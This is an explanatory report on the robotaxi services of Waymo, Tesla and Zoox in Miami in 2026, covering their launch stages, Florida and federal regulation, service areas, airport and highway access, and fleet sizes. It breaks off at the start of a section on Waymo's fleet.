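# Tesla, Waymo and Zoox robotaxis in Miami in 2026

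## How three driverless taxi services came to Miami

A robotaxi is a driverless car that passengers hail through an app. In July 2026, three American companies had robotaxis on the streets of Miami. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had been carrying members of the public since January. Tesla, the electric-car maker that Elon Musk runs, opened a service called Robotaxi on 3 July. Zoox, which Amazon owns, was still testing.

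Some news reports put Waymo's start in April instead. "Launch" has no fixed meaning in this business, because a company can put cars on the road months before it lets anyone ride, and can let some people ride months before it opens the service to everyone.

### The parts of a robotaxi service

In Miami, Waymo has used the Jaguar I-PACE, an ordinary electric car fitted with Waymo's own equipment. Tesla uses its Model Y, which it also sells to the public. Zoox builds its own vehicle, which has subway-style sliding doors, four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. Each car carries an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do the driving. Waymo calls its system the Waymo Driver, and Tesla calls its software Full Self-Driving, or FSD.

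A passenger enters a pickup point and a destination in the app. Both must lie inside the geofence, the mapped boundary within which the service operates. The company sets this boundary and can change it, so a city reported to have robotaxis may have them in only a few neighborhoods. Dispatch software then assigns an available car, which drives to the passenger and on to the destination. Sometimes the car meets a situation its software cannot resolve, such as a dead traffic light with a police officer waving cars through. Remote staff can then answer a query from the system or suggest a path, while the car keeps driving itself. The industry calls this remote assistance. It differs from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere directly controls the steering and speed.

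Robotaxis need charging, cleaning and repair between rides, so the company needs a depot. It can hire a contractor for this work, as Waymo did in Miami with its partner Moove, a firm that manages vehicle fleets. Capital Analytics Associates' *Miami becomes newest testbed as Waymo deploys driverless robotaxi fleet* lists maintenance, charging logistics and depot oversight among Moove's tasks. Waymo kept the app and the driving system.

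### Level 2 and Level 4

Engineers and regulators classify automated cars on a scale from 0 to 5, published by the standards body SAE International. Levels 2 and 4 matter in Miami. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed at the same time, but a human driver must always watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system does all the driving, but only within limits the developer sets, such as a geofence, certain types of road or certain weather. If something fails, the system must bring the car to a safe state by itself, because nobody has to be ready to take over.

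The scale describes who is responsible for catching a mistake, and it is a poor guide to how well a car drives. A Level 2 car may go hundreds of miles without its driver touching the wheel, but it is still Level 2 because its maker relies on the driver to notice a serious error.

The version of Tesla's FSD that private owners use is a Level 2 system, and Tesla includes "Supervised" in its name. A Model Y that carries a passenger across Miami with no employee aboard uses the same FSD brand but has to do a Level 4 job. Tesla calls such rides "unsupervised", meaning that no employee is in the car, though staff may still be watching remotely. Waymo and Zoox have aimed at Level 4 all along. Their test cars counted as Level 4 prototypes even with an employee at the wheel, because the level depends on what the designers intend the finished system to do.

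### From testing to open service

A company usually enters a city in steps. In July and August 2026, Waymo described most of them in short posts about its newer cities. First the car drives itself while a safety driver, an employee who can take over the controls, sits behind the wheel. Then the car drives with nobody at the wheel, and only employees may ride. After that Waymo admits people from an interest list, and finally anyone who downloads the app.

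During testing, the public cannot ride, whether or not someone sits at the wheel. During the invited stage, the company chooses which members of the public can ride and how many. Once the service is open, anyone with the app can ride.

The invitation-only stage lets a company match the number of riders to the number of cars. When Zoox opened a waitlist in San Francisco in November 2025, it admitted people based on their location and how many vehicles it had added (Claims Journal, 2025). Zoox gave these early riders, whom it calls Zoox Explorers, free rides and wanted feedback in return.

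Some robotaxi companies remove the employee from the car before they open the service to the public, and others do so afterward. Waymo removed the employee from the driver's seat in Miami before it took any public riders. Tesla took riders in Austin, its first city, while an employee still sat in the passenger seat.

### What draws the companies to Miami, and what makes it hard

Miami has many visitors, and those without cars are natural customers for taxis. Waymo pitched its service to both residents and tourists. For its first Miami rides, Zoox picked what it called a "high-demand ride-hailing area near the water", according to WLRN's *Zoox to begin testing robotaxi service in Miami and Austin* (2026). The city also has no snow or ice for a driving system to handle.

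Miami's downpours arrive with little warning, hide lane markings and interfere with sensors. Traffic is dense, and locals generally agree that people drive badly; Miami New Times called the traffic a nightmare before the robotaxis came. CBS News' *Waymo begins much-anticipated service in South Florida* (2026) describes a CBS News Miami reporter's ride in a Waymo just before the service started. At a busy intersection, another driver attempted an improper left turn with part of the car on the sidewalk, and the Waymo went straight instead of making its own left turn.

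Miami's geography also makes driverless service harder. Cars cross Biscayne Bay between Miami and Miami Beach on a handful of causeways. If a robotaxi stops on a causeway because its software can't handle a situation, it has no side street to turn into, and the traffic behind it has few other routes across.

### Waymo: from rain tests to open service

Waymo first brought test cars to Florida in 2019 to see how its sensors coped with heavy rain. It was not planning a passenger service there at the time. In December 2024 it announced one for Miami in a post titled *Next stop*, where it credited the earlier trips with advancing its system. Waymo said its Jaguars would return to the city's streets in early 2025 and begin carrying riders in 2026, and it met both dates.

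The cars spent most of 2025 learning the area with safety drivers aboard. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes the method the company uses in every new city. Engineers compare how the system drives there with a baseline they already trust, and look for local features that explain any difference. When they find one, they refine the software, test the change in simulation and on real roads, and send it to the fleet in a regular update. Waymo added that it finds fewer such features in each new city.

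By January 2026, Miami residents had posted videos of Waymo cars at broken traffic lights and complicated intersections. In some, several cars had stopped or seemed unable to proceed. Franklin Trujillo, Waymo's director of commercialization programs, told CBS News that the company took such events very seriously and could correct them through software. The videos can't be used to estimate how often cars get stuck, because people rarely film trips that go well, but they do show that a year of local training had not prepared the cars for every intersection.

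In November 2025 Waymo removed the safety drivers from its cars in Miami, the first of five new cities where it did so. *Waymo’s Autonomous Taxis Are Coming To Five More U.S. Cities* (Dnistran, 2025) reported on 19 November that the change in Miami had already happened. For the next two months the cars drove around the city without public passengers.

The first of those passengers rode on 22 January 2026. Nearly 10,000 residents had signed up by then, and Waymo invited them on a rolling basis to ride in an initial zone of 60 square miles. On 15 April it dropped the invitation requirement, so anyone in Miami, resident or visitor, could download the app and order a car.

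Sources give different dates for Waymo's Miami launch because the service opened in two stages. WLRN, writing in March, gave January, when the first riders from outside the company got in. The Next Web's *Tesla brings its Robotaxi to Miami, and drops the safety monitor*, written in July, gives April. Refresh Miami, a local technology news site, reports that Waymo launched "to everyone" in April after serving a limited number of people.

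January is the better date for the start of public service because the invited stage was large. Waymo's *Florida’s New Way to Ride* reports that more than 150,000 people from the interest list had ridden in Miami and Orlando by the time both cities opened fully. Waymo did not split the figure between the two cities, so Miami's share is unknown. April is when a visitor without an invitation could first count on getting a ride.

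### Tesla: a short public path

Tesla named Miami in November 2025 as one of the next five cities for its Robotaxi service. Waymo removed its safety drivers there a week later, a coincidence noted in Refresh Miami's *Waymo brings fully autonomous driving to Miami*. Musk gave no timetable at first, but Tesla later planned to enter Miami, Phoenix, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas in the first half of 2026. According to Quartz, Tesla gradually replaced that deadline with vaguer language about preparations.

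Musk told investors on Tesla's April earnings call that the pace was slow because the company would not push for growth until a rewritten version of FSD had brought the necessary safety improvements. On the same call, he spoke of serving a dozen states by the end of the year, which is hard to reconcile with that caution.

Tesla opened in Miami on Friday, 3 July 2026, announcing it in a one-line post on X. It had missed its deadline by three days and had not yet opened in the other four cities on the list. The first zone was small and in the west of the Miami area, well away from downtown. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, said that the cars there ran without a safety monitor, an employee who rides along to watch the car and can stop it. The Next Web described Miami as the first city where Tesla had run without monitors from the opening day.

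Tesla introduced empty driver's seats and open access to the Miami public at the same time, whereas Waymo took five months to go from the first to the second. Neither Quartz nor The Next Web mentions an invitation-only stage for Tesla. Tesla must have prepared the area beforehand, but it has published much less about that work than Waymo has.

Tesla has said that a second vehicle, the Cybercab, will join its Miami service on 10 December 2026, as Kothari reported on 2 December in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The Cybercab is a two-door car without pedals or a steering wheel. Coverage of its launch date may confuse later readers, much as the April date did for Waymo, because Tesla's Miami service has run with the Model Y since July.

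### Zoox: the longest test

Zoox announced its move into Miami on 5 June 2024, half a year before Waymo did. IoT World Today's *Amazon Zoox Self-Driving Taxi to Test in Miami, Austin* reported that the company intended to test in the city but had no plans yet for public rides.

The test cars were Toyota Highlanders that Zoox had fitted with its sensors and software. They mapped the streets and gathered training data with safety drivers aboard, and Zoox then transferred what it had collected to its own vehicle, as Awan (2026) explains in *Zoox expands San Francisco and Las Vegas robotaxi service*. The Zoox robotaxi has no steering wheel, so the company needs a conventional car for the stage at which a safety driver may have to take over. Waymo can use the same Jaguar for both testing and paid rides.

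On 24 March 2026 Zoox announced that it would bring its own vehicle to Miami. According to the announcement, which appears in CleanTechnica's *Zoox Hits Big Milestone*, the robotaxi would start in a small area and carry Zoox employees, their families and their friends. Zoox Explorers, the invited members of the public, would follow "later this year".

The vehicle appears to have begun driving in Miami in spring 2026, but the exact date is unclear. A press document that Zoox (2026) issued in March still listed only the retrofitted test fleet there. WLRN had reported that tests would start in the spring, and on 1 April Awan described the robotaxi's deployment as already under way.

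Zoox does not appear to have opened its Miami service to the public since. In July, Refresh Miami wrote that the company had not yet rolled out regular service in the city. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026), published on 25 November, is the most recent evidence and covers Zoox's markets one by one. Las Vegas has a public service that now charges fares, and San Francisco has the early rider program. Hall writes only that the vehicle began driving in Miami earlier in the year. Hall does not state that outsiders cannot ride there, but would presumably have listed Miami beside San Francisco if it had an Explorers program. If that reading is right, Zoox then had about five weeks left to keep its promise of Explorers in Miami before the end of 2026.

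## The rules that let a driverless car carry passengers in Florida

Florida does not require a permit for driverless cars, so Waymo and Tesla did not need one, and Zoox will not need one if it opens its Miami service to outside riders. A 2019 state law allows cars to drive themselves on public roads with nobody inside and leaves state agencies and cities almost nothing to approve. Federal law governs vehicle design, and it has been a much bigger obstacle for Zoox than for its rivals because Zoox's robotaxi has no brake pedal.

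### The software as legal operator

Florida's main provision is section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes, *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024). It allows a fully autonomous vehicle to operate in the state whether or not a person is aboard. While the automated driving system is driving, it counts as the vehicle's operator even if someone is inside, so a Waymo passenger is not legally the driver.

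Section 316.85 bars any reading of the traffic laws that would require a licensed human. Without this rule, an empty car might break the law by having no license holder in it. *Exemption* (2025), another section of the Florida Statutes, also takes driverless cars out of the chapter on driver's licenses.

It is less clear who pays when the software injures someone. Florida shields the original carmaker from liability but not the company running the robotaxis, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo says it’s bringing its fully driverless robotaxis to Miami* (December 2024). That helps Jaguar, which builds Waymo's cars, more than Waymo, and presumably does little for Tesla, which builds and runs its own. Smatko (2026), in *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida*, found no reported Florida court decision on injuries from fully autonomous vehicles as of June.

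Section 319.145 of the Florida Statutes (2024) also requires that a fully autonomous car be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" if a failure leaves its system unable to do all the driving it was designed for. The statute defines this as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop with the hazard lamps on. A car that stops in a lane on one of Miami's causeways could meet that definition and still block the traffic behind it.

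A car that is not fully autonomous has another option. It can alert a licensed human on board, who must then take over.

Remote driving is legal too. According to the Florida Senate's summary of the 2019 act, a remote operator must be physically in the United States and hold an American driver's license. The act also exempts driverless cars from some duties that a person in the car would normally perform after a crash, such as giving information and rendering aid.

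A company that offers driverless rides through an app must follow the state's rules for ride-hailing companies such as Uber, except those that make sense only for a human driver. Florida also requires each car to have at least $1 million in primary liability cover for death, injury and property damage while it is logged on to the service. Under the Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; insurance requirements* (2024), the car's owner or the ride-hailing network can hold the policy, or they can combine their policies.

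### What Miami-Dade and the cities can still decide

Section 316.85 bars local governments from imposing any tax, fee, for-hire vehicle rule "or other requirement" on autonomous vehicles, their driving systems or the people who operate them. Miami cannot cap the number of robotaxis, charge the companies per ride or require them to hand over safety data as a condition of service. Rules for all traffic, such as street closures, presumably still apply to robotaxis, because section 319.145 requires them to be able to obey traffic law.

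The ban has an exception that lets airports and seaports charge reasonable fees, in line with what similar companies pay there, and choose where the cars wait and pick people up. This gives Miami-Dade County some bargaining power, since it runs both Miami International Airport and the seaport. The exception mentions only fees and locations, so it is unclear whether the airport could turn robotaxis away altogether. When Waymo began public rides in January 2026, it said airport service was coming soon.

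A 2026 House bill by Representative Nixon would have tightened the state's rules from 1 July, two days before Tesla opened in Miami (Florida Senate, *HB 1469*, 2026). It would have barred autonomous vehicles from carrying passengers for hire without a licensed human aboard to monitor the vehicle and take control if necessary (Florida House of Representatives, *HB 1469*, 2026). Waymo would have had to put human monitors back in its cars, and Zoox could not have complied because its vehicle has no manual controls.

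The bill died in its first subcommittee on 13 March. Two Senate bills died the same day:

- Florida Senate's *SB 1258* (2026) would have required a human aboard autonomous vehicles that deliver goods to homes and businesses. It also asked for a state report on the technology's effects on public safety and transportation jobs.
- SB 1616 would have helped the industry by limiting the liability of companies that make or develop driving systems, according to the bill tracker LobbyTools (2026).

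### The dispute over light regulation

The Miami Herald reported in 2024 that the city did not regulate autonomous vehicles and could not see or certify the companies' safety data, and that nobody else in Florida did so either. Little had changed by the time Waymo began public rides. The Herald's *Want to ride in a driverless vehicle?* (2026) described the service as "not subject to routine regulation by any government agency". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, can still investigate a company and force a recall after something goes wrong.

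Florida's legislators said they overrode local rules for the sake of uniformity, which a robotaxi company would also want. Waymo's first Miami zone covered Miami, Coral Gables, South Miami and West Miami, so without the override a short ride could have passed through several sets of rules.

Supporters of light regulation also argue that software does not drive drunk, and that delaying a safer alternative to human drivers leads to more deaths. Henry Liu, who runs autonomous-vehicle test facilities at the University of Michigan, told the Herald in 2024 that Waymo was probably safe enough to use at the small scale and low speeds at which it then operated.

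But Liu pointed out that no third party had rigorously reviewed the cars, and has urged the federal government to require something like a driving test. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Waymo of publishing data selectively. "Basically you are trusting Waymo to do the right thing," he told the paper. He thought a passenger would probably be fine and worried more about people outside the car. Unlike passengers, pedestrians have no say in whether they encounter a robotaxi.

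San Francisco officials complained that robotaxis drove through caution tape and blocked fire trucks, but the city had no power to stop them. The problem has continued elsewhere. Carrier Management (2026) reported that in July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told developers to fix "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other first responders. If this happened in Miami, the fire department could complain to the company or to NHTSA, but the city could not pass an ordinance against it.

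Uniformity is a good reason to avoid 34 different rulebooks in one county, but Florida could require companies to share safety data through a single set of state rules. Experts told the Herald that the cars would need to drive billions of miles before anyone could judge their safety. That is a fair point about deaths, since human drivers in the United States cause roughly one per 100 million miles. Outsiders could compare rates of common crashes after much less driving if they could see the data.

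### Why Tesla needed a driver in the Bay Area

California regulates driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. InsideEVs reported that Zoox would need permits from both agencies to launch a paid service there.

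Tesla did not have the permits for driverless service in California in July 2026, so its Bay Area rides had a human at the wheel. In Florida, Tesla could remove the safety monitor without any agency's approval and decide for itself when its software was ready. California's cities have little more power over robotaxis than Miami does, but California's state agencies check each step.

### Federal standards for cars with human controls

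NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors and how well a car protects people in a crash. A manufacturer generally may not sell a vehicle or put it on the market unless it meets every applicable standard, as NHTSA explained in the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). The manufacturer certifies compliance itself, and NHTSA does not approve models beforehand.

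Waymo's Jaguar and Tesla's Model Y left the factory with steering wheels, pedals and mirrors, so they meet the standards even when nobody touches the controls. The standards do not yet cover how well an automated system drives, so a company can put new driving software in a compliant car without first passing a federal test.

NHTSA is working on the first such performance standards. *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium for this work. Morrison expects the first standards before the end of the Trump administration.

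Zoox's vehicle conflicts with parts of eight existing standards. The brake standard requires a pedal, which Zoox left out because no human is meant to drive the vehicle. Others cover windshield wipers, defrosting, rear visibility, lamps, window glass and crash protection for occupants.

### Zoox's route to charging fares

Zoox first certified that its vehicle met federal safety standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation into that certification. The agency closed the investigation when it gave Zoox a demonstration exemption in August 2025. In return, Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that the vehicle met all the standards, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported.

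The exemption let Zoox carry members of the public but not charge them. In its letter to the company, NHTSA (2025) allowed the vehicles only on listed roads in San Francisco, nearby Foster City and Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. Zoox could run no more than 50 at once until it had filed a month of reports and met with the agency. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty at all times and ready to make any vehicle stop or pull over.

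The letter also banned operation in heavy rain and on flooded roads. The same ban in Miami would interrupt service during many summer storms.

Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) listed Miami and Austin as later demonstration cities, but NHTSA's August letter did not cover them. Zoox needed further permission for any change of route. It presumably got that permission, since its vehicle was driving in Miami by spring 2026.

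Zoox needed a different kind of exemption to charge fares, and applied for it on 22 August 2025. The company had to show that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met the standards, and that the exemption would serve the public interest. NHTSA asked for public comments in March 2026 and announced its approval on 30 July.

The new exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public. It must keep its remote operators in the United States, publish maps of where the vehicles run, and report crashes and inappropriate stops. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

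Morrison said that the vehicle's systems exceeded the performance required of a compliant car, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would behave properly. NHTSA will therefore issue Operational Authorizations, which it can expand as the technology matures.

The agency also changed its rules so that an exemption can cover vehicles built before it was granted. Without that change, Zoox might have had to build new vehicles before it could charge for rides.

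Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August, the date Axios had reported the week before in *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas*. Federal approval alone was not enough because Nevada requires its own permit for paid rides.

Florida has no such permit, and its cities cannot create one. State law also allows for vehicles like Zoox's. The Florida Senate's text of section 319.145 provides for a certification label that refers to a federal exemption. Under Florida law, Zoox can charge fares in Miami once it has the required insurance and follows the ride-hailing rules. It would still have to follow NHTSA's Operational Authorizations, which may limit where and how it can run. Smart Cities Dive reported that Zoox named Miami and Austin as its next cities for public rides.

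Tesla's Cybercab also lacks human controls. InsideEVs wrote that it would need an approval similar to Zoox's, and Carrier Management reported in July that Tesla had not explained how it would get one. To carry passengers in Miami on 10 December as planned, the Cybercab must meet the current federal standards or have an exemption. NHTSA has proposed changes to several standards, including the one on brakes, and expects that vehicles without human controls may eventually need no individual exemptions.

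### The federal crash-reporting order

Because no Florida agency reviews the companies' safety data, the main public record of robotaxi crashes in Miami is federal. NHTSA created it in 2021 with Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. For a robotaxi, the order applies if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, whether or not the robotaxi caused it.

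NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to a hospital or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. They report less serious robotaxi crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Each report gives the date, place, vehicle, road conditions and injuries, and describes what happened.

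NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without the written account, a reader may learn that a robotaxi and another car collided but not whether the robotaxi was standing still.

The order also does not require companies to report miles driven, so anyone comparing Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates in Miami has to get the mileage from the companies or estimate it.

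Under the 2025 demonstration exemption, NHTSA required Zoox to report to the agency each vehicle's monthly mileage and any occasion when one stood in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not continue without help. NHTSA withheld all the appendices from the public version of the exemption letter and blacked out specific limits on remote operations because Zoox had claimed them as confidential.

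## Where the cars go in Miami

In July 2026 Waymo served about 150 square miles of the Miami area, from Dadeland in the south to Miami Gardens in the north, including Miami Beach. Zoox was testing in a small area near the water and had not opened it to the public. Tesla's zone covered 10 to 14 square miles in the west and did not include downtown or the beach. Tesla has since expanded to downtown and Biscayne Bay. Neither Waymo nor Tesla is known to pick up riders at the terminals of Miami International Airport.

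### How a company draws a geofence

A company starts with streets that its test cars have mapped and driven many times. It also has to consider how far those streets are from its depot. Cars earn nothing on the empty drive there and back, which is one reason to keep the first zone compact.

Demand also affects where the cars go. In its first zone, Tesla gave priority to busy routes linked to the airport, Refresh Miami reported. But it avoided the crowded downtown, as it had when it opened in Dallas and Houston, according to The Next Web.

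Within its service area, a company can open different types of roads and stops at different times. Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone on 4 August 2026, while it was still testing at the Love Field airport terminals. It had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways, which it called the final step before offering freeway routes to the public. Until freeways open in such a city, a car may take a slower route.

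Area, which news reports usually use to compare zones, is a poor measure of how useful a zone is to riders. Both ends of a trip must lie inside the zone, so doubling the area roughly quadruples the possible pairs of pickup and destination. But most of those pairs are trips that few people want, and a few square miles of offices or beach hotels can be more useful to riders than a much larger residential district.

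A bigger zone also spreads the same cars more thinly. Tesla's zone in Austin grew from 20 square miles to about 245 in nearly a year. Electrek's *Tesla maps a tiny Robotaxi zone in Miami* reports that only about 20 vehicles were running in the enlarged zone. Waits routinely passed 15 minutes, and no car was available in more than a quarter of checks.

### Waymo's growth from 60 to 150 square miles

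Waymo's first 60 square miles were all on the mainland and included Brickell, Wynwood, the Design District and Coral Gables. On 5 March it added Miami Beach, Surfside and Bal Harbour, on the barrier island across the bay. This brought the total to 100 square miles, a Waymo spokesperson said (Odom, 2026, *Waymo just expanded to Miami Beach and other ocean towns. See details*). On the mainland, the zone ran south to Dadeland, north to Northwest 46th Street and west to the Palmetto Expressway.

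The three beach towns together have less than 10 square miles of land, yet the total rose by 40. Odom describes no change to the mainland limits, so much of the difference is probably water in Biscayne Bay. The expansion therefore added fewer streets than 40 square miles of land would have. It was still valuable for visitors, because many of them stay on the beach.

Waymo next extended its service area shortly before the soccer World Cup opened in June. Its *Announcements* describes the extension as more than 50 additional square miles, including Hard Rock Stadium, where Miami's matches took place. Premier Guide Miami's *Waymo Expands Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Across Miami, Covering 150 Square Miles* gives the new total as 150 square miles and lists the added places as North Miami, Biscayne Park, Miami Shores, Little River, Miami Gardens and an area near Aventura Mall. A local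 guide site is a weak source for the total, but its number agrees with the sum of Waymo's own two figures.

*Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Miami* (Alvarez, 2026) gave an outdated figure of roughly 60 square miles for Waymo's zone, less than half its size by then.

Waymo's zone has probably stayed at about 150 square miles since then. As of late November, the company's list of announcements included no later expansion in Miami, even though it included changes as small as adding more of Taft, a community near Orlando.

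### Tesla's move from the western suburbs to the bay

Tesla announced its Miami zone with a map. Refresh Miami and Teslarati put the area at 10 to 14 square miles. That was smaller than Tesla's first zones in Austin, Houston and Dallas, which Electrek estimated at 20 to 35 square miles.

Alvarez read the map as covering West Miami, the Fontainebleau area and the airport. The zone reached from the edge of Doral in the north to the northern edge of Coral Gables in the southeast. Electrek described a similar area, a strip from West Miami toward Doral and Sweetwater, but without the airport.

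Tesla's zone was less than a tenth the size of Waymo's, but part of it lay outside Waymo's. It included Fontainebleau, which is west of the Palmetto Expressway, where Waymo's zone ended, and the places Waymo added before the World Cup were all in the north. Some people in the western suburbs could therefore order a Tesla robotaxi but not a Waymo.

Tesla expanded east in mid-November. EVwire reported on 16 November that the zone had nearly doubled to about 50 square miles and now reached Biscayne Bay. *特斯拉扩大迈阿密Robotaxi服务范围至152.8平方公里* (2026), published the next day by the Chinese site DoNews, gave a larger figure of 152.8 square kilometers (59 square miles), up from 31 square miles. It listed downtown and Brickell among the additions and said that Miami Beach was still outside the zone. DoNews disclosed that an AI model wrote the item, so EVwire's figure is safer.

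Both reports imply that the zone already covered 25 to 31 square miles before the November expansion, at least about twice the July estimates. Either Tesla had enlarged it since July with little notice, or the first estimates were too low. Tesla's zone now covers about 50 square miles, a third of the area of Waymo's, and includes the main business district.

### Zoox's unpublished boundaries

Zoox has described its Miami service area only in general terms. Engadget's *Zoox is bringing its robotaxi to new cities* called it a small part of the city, and Refresh Miami repeated the company's description of it as near the water. That could mean Brickell, Edgewater, Coconut Grove or Miami Beach. Zoox should provide more detail later, because its federal exemption requires it to publish maps.

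The size of a service area in square miles may be even less useful to riders for Zoox than for its rivals. In Las Vegas, Zoox has expanded partly by adding specific pickup locations, such as the convention center and most of the major hotels on the Strip. If it does the same in Miami, riders will need to know which stops it serves.

### Miami International Airport

The airport is south of Northwest 46th Street and east of the Palmetto Expressway, which puts it within the outer limits of Waymo's zone, but Waymo has left it out. Waymo was already testing there in January, according to TTNews' *Waymo Launches Miami Robotaxi Service, Testing at Airport*. When Waymo opened to everyone in April, the Miami Herald reported that the airport was still excluded.

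Waymo's Miami service appears to exclude the airport now. By late November Waymo had announced airport service in San Antonio, Nashville and Las Vegas during the year, but not in Miami.

A robotaxi needs somewhere to stop at the terminals, and the airport controls those roads, so adding the airport to a geofence would not be enough. San Francisco's airport let Waymo in by stages, starting with a pilot program in September 2025. The airport's *Waymo Approved to Begin Passenger Service at SFO* (2026) announced the final phase in January 2026, initially for selected passengers.

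The situation in Orlando is similar. WFTV's *Waymo completes test runs at Orlando International Airport* (2026) reported on 9 November that Waymo had finished its tests and was waiting for the airport's approval. This suggests that Waymo does not start service at an airport without the airport's agreement, whatever Florida law allows the airport to refuse. The delay in Miami could be due to Waymo's own testing or to the county-run airport.

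Sources disagree about whether Tesla's first zone included the airport. Reuters, as cited by Refresh Miami, reported that it did, and Alvarez read the map the same way. Electrek wrote that it did not.

The airport's land was probably inside the zone. Electrek's description of the boundaries is hard to reconcile with the local geography. It put the Palmetto Expressway on the northern side and US 41 on the southern side, but the Palmetto runs north to south in that part of the county, and the city of West Miami, which Electrek placed in the zone, lies south of US 41. Reuters named several roads, including State Road 953, better known as LeJeune Road, which runs along the airport's eastern side.

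None of these reports describes a Tesla picking up or dropping off passengers at a terminal. Electrek may have meant only that Tesla did not serve the airport itself, in which case all three reports could be right. A traveler in July could reasonably expect a Tesla to reach a hotel or office near the airport but could not count on a drop-off at departures. The reports on the November expansion do not mention terminal service either.

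If Tesla's zone included the airport, the airport also inflated the zone's size. The airport grounds cover about five square miles, between a third and a half of the zone's area as estimated in July, and much of that land is runway.

Zoox started its first airport service in September, in Las Vegas (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*).

### Causeways and highways

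When Waymo began serving Miami Beach in March, its cars crossed the bay on the MacArthur and Venetian causeways. They did not use the Julia Tuttle Causeway, probably because it carries Interstate 195 and Waymo did not yet take riders on highways in Miami. A rider going from the Design District to the middle of Miami Beach had to detour south.

Long trips were slow because the cars did not use highways. According to the Miami Herald's *Where will Waymo take you in Miami?*, two of its reporters took 56 minutes in February to ride from an office park near the airport to Brickell City Centre. The same trip by Uber would have taken an estimated 20 minutes or so.

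Waymo started offering highway trips in April. The roads were I-95, the Dolphin Expressway and the Palmetto Expressway (WSVN, 2026). Riders had to ask for access in the app, and only some received it. Waymo's *Freeway routes* said that even those riders would not get a highway route on every trip.

Waymo's freeway option in Miami lasted about six weeks. In late May, Waymo stopped using freeways across the United States while it improved its software for construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*. It resumed freeway rides on 29 July, but only in Phoenix. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported that Miami would follow "soon".

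It is unclear whether Miami has followed. Waymo's list of announcements has no entry for Miami, but it also omits the July return in Phoenix, so the missing entry is only weak evidence that Miami has not followed.

In July, Waymo served a large zone without using highways. Tesla's zone was small, and Refresh Miami reported that its cars were using the highways there. Highways save little time in a zone only a few miles across. They have mattered more to Tesla since November, because the Dolphin Expressway links the western suburbs with downtown.

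### Hours of operation

Waymo's *Service areas* lists rides 24 hours a day, seven days a week. In July, Tesla's support page listed hours of 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. Central Time, the time zone of most of Texas. That would be 7 a.m. to 3 a.m. in Miami, but Alvarez suspected that Tesla had not updated the page for its new city.

On either reading, Tesla's service was closed for four hours a night, when some people are leaving bars and others are setting out for early flights. It probably no longer closes overnight, as DoNews reported that Tesla began running around the clock in eight American cities, presumably including Miami, on 12 November.

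### Five trips compared

The table shows how these boundaries affect five trips, first in July 2026 and then in early December. It leaves out Zoox, which does not appear to have been open to the public in Miami on either date.

| Trip | Waymo, July | Tesla, July | Waymo, December | Tesla, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brickell to Miami Beach | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| West Miami to Brickell | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, going by DoNews |
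| Downtown to Hard Rock Stadium | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| West Miami to Fontainebleau | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doral to an airport terminal | No | Unconfirmed | No | Unconfirmed |

The trip a tourist is most likely to want is from Brickell to Miami Beach, and Waymo is still the only robotaxi service that offers it. Tesla's zone now reaches the western shore of Biscayne Bay but apparently stops there.

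Since November, someone living in West Miami, in Tesla's original zone, has been able to take a Tesla robotaxi to work in Brickell, the business district. In July, the same trip required a Waymo or a human driver.

Hard Rock Stadium is about 15 miles north of downtown. In July, Waymo's cars had to make the whole trip on surface streets, so fans could take one to a World Cup match but had to allow extra time. The reports on Tesla's November expansion don't mention any areas that far north.

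Few visitors would go from West Miami to Fontainebleau, but residents might, to shop or see family. Tesla could take them from the first day of its Miami service, except in the middle of the night. Waymo could not make the trip because Fontainebleau is across the Palmetto Expressway, outside its service area.

The trip from Doral to the airport is only a few miles, but it is the hardest of the five. Waymo does not appear to serve Doral or the airport. Tesla's July zone reached only the edge of Doral, and a rider picked up there might have had to get out short of the terminal.

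## How many cars there are, how long riders wait and what they pay

Waymo said in January 2026 that it would start in Miami with fewer than 100 cars. Tesla appears to have had two when it opened there in July. Zoox has given no figure for Miami, but by August it had built just over 100 vehicles for all its cities. With so few cars, waits can be long. In February, two reporters took a Waymo across town. Including the wait, the trip took more than three times as long as an Uber would have and cost about $10 more.

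### Waymo's fleet

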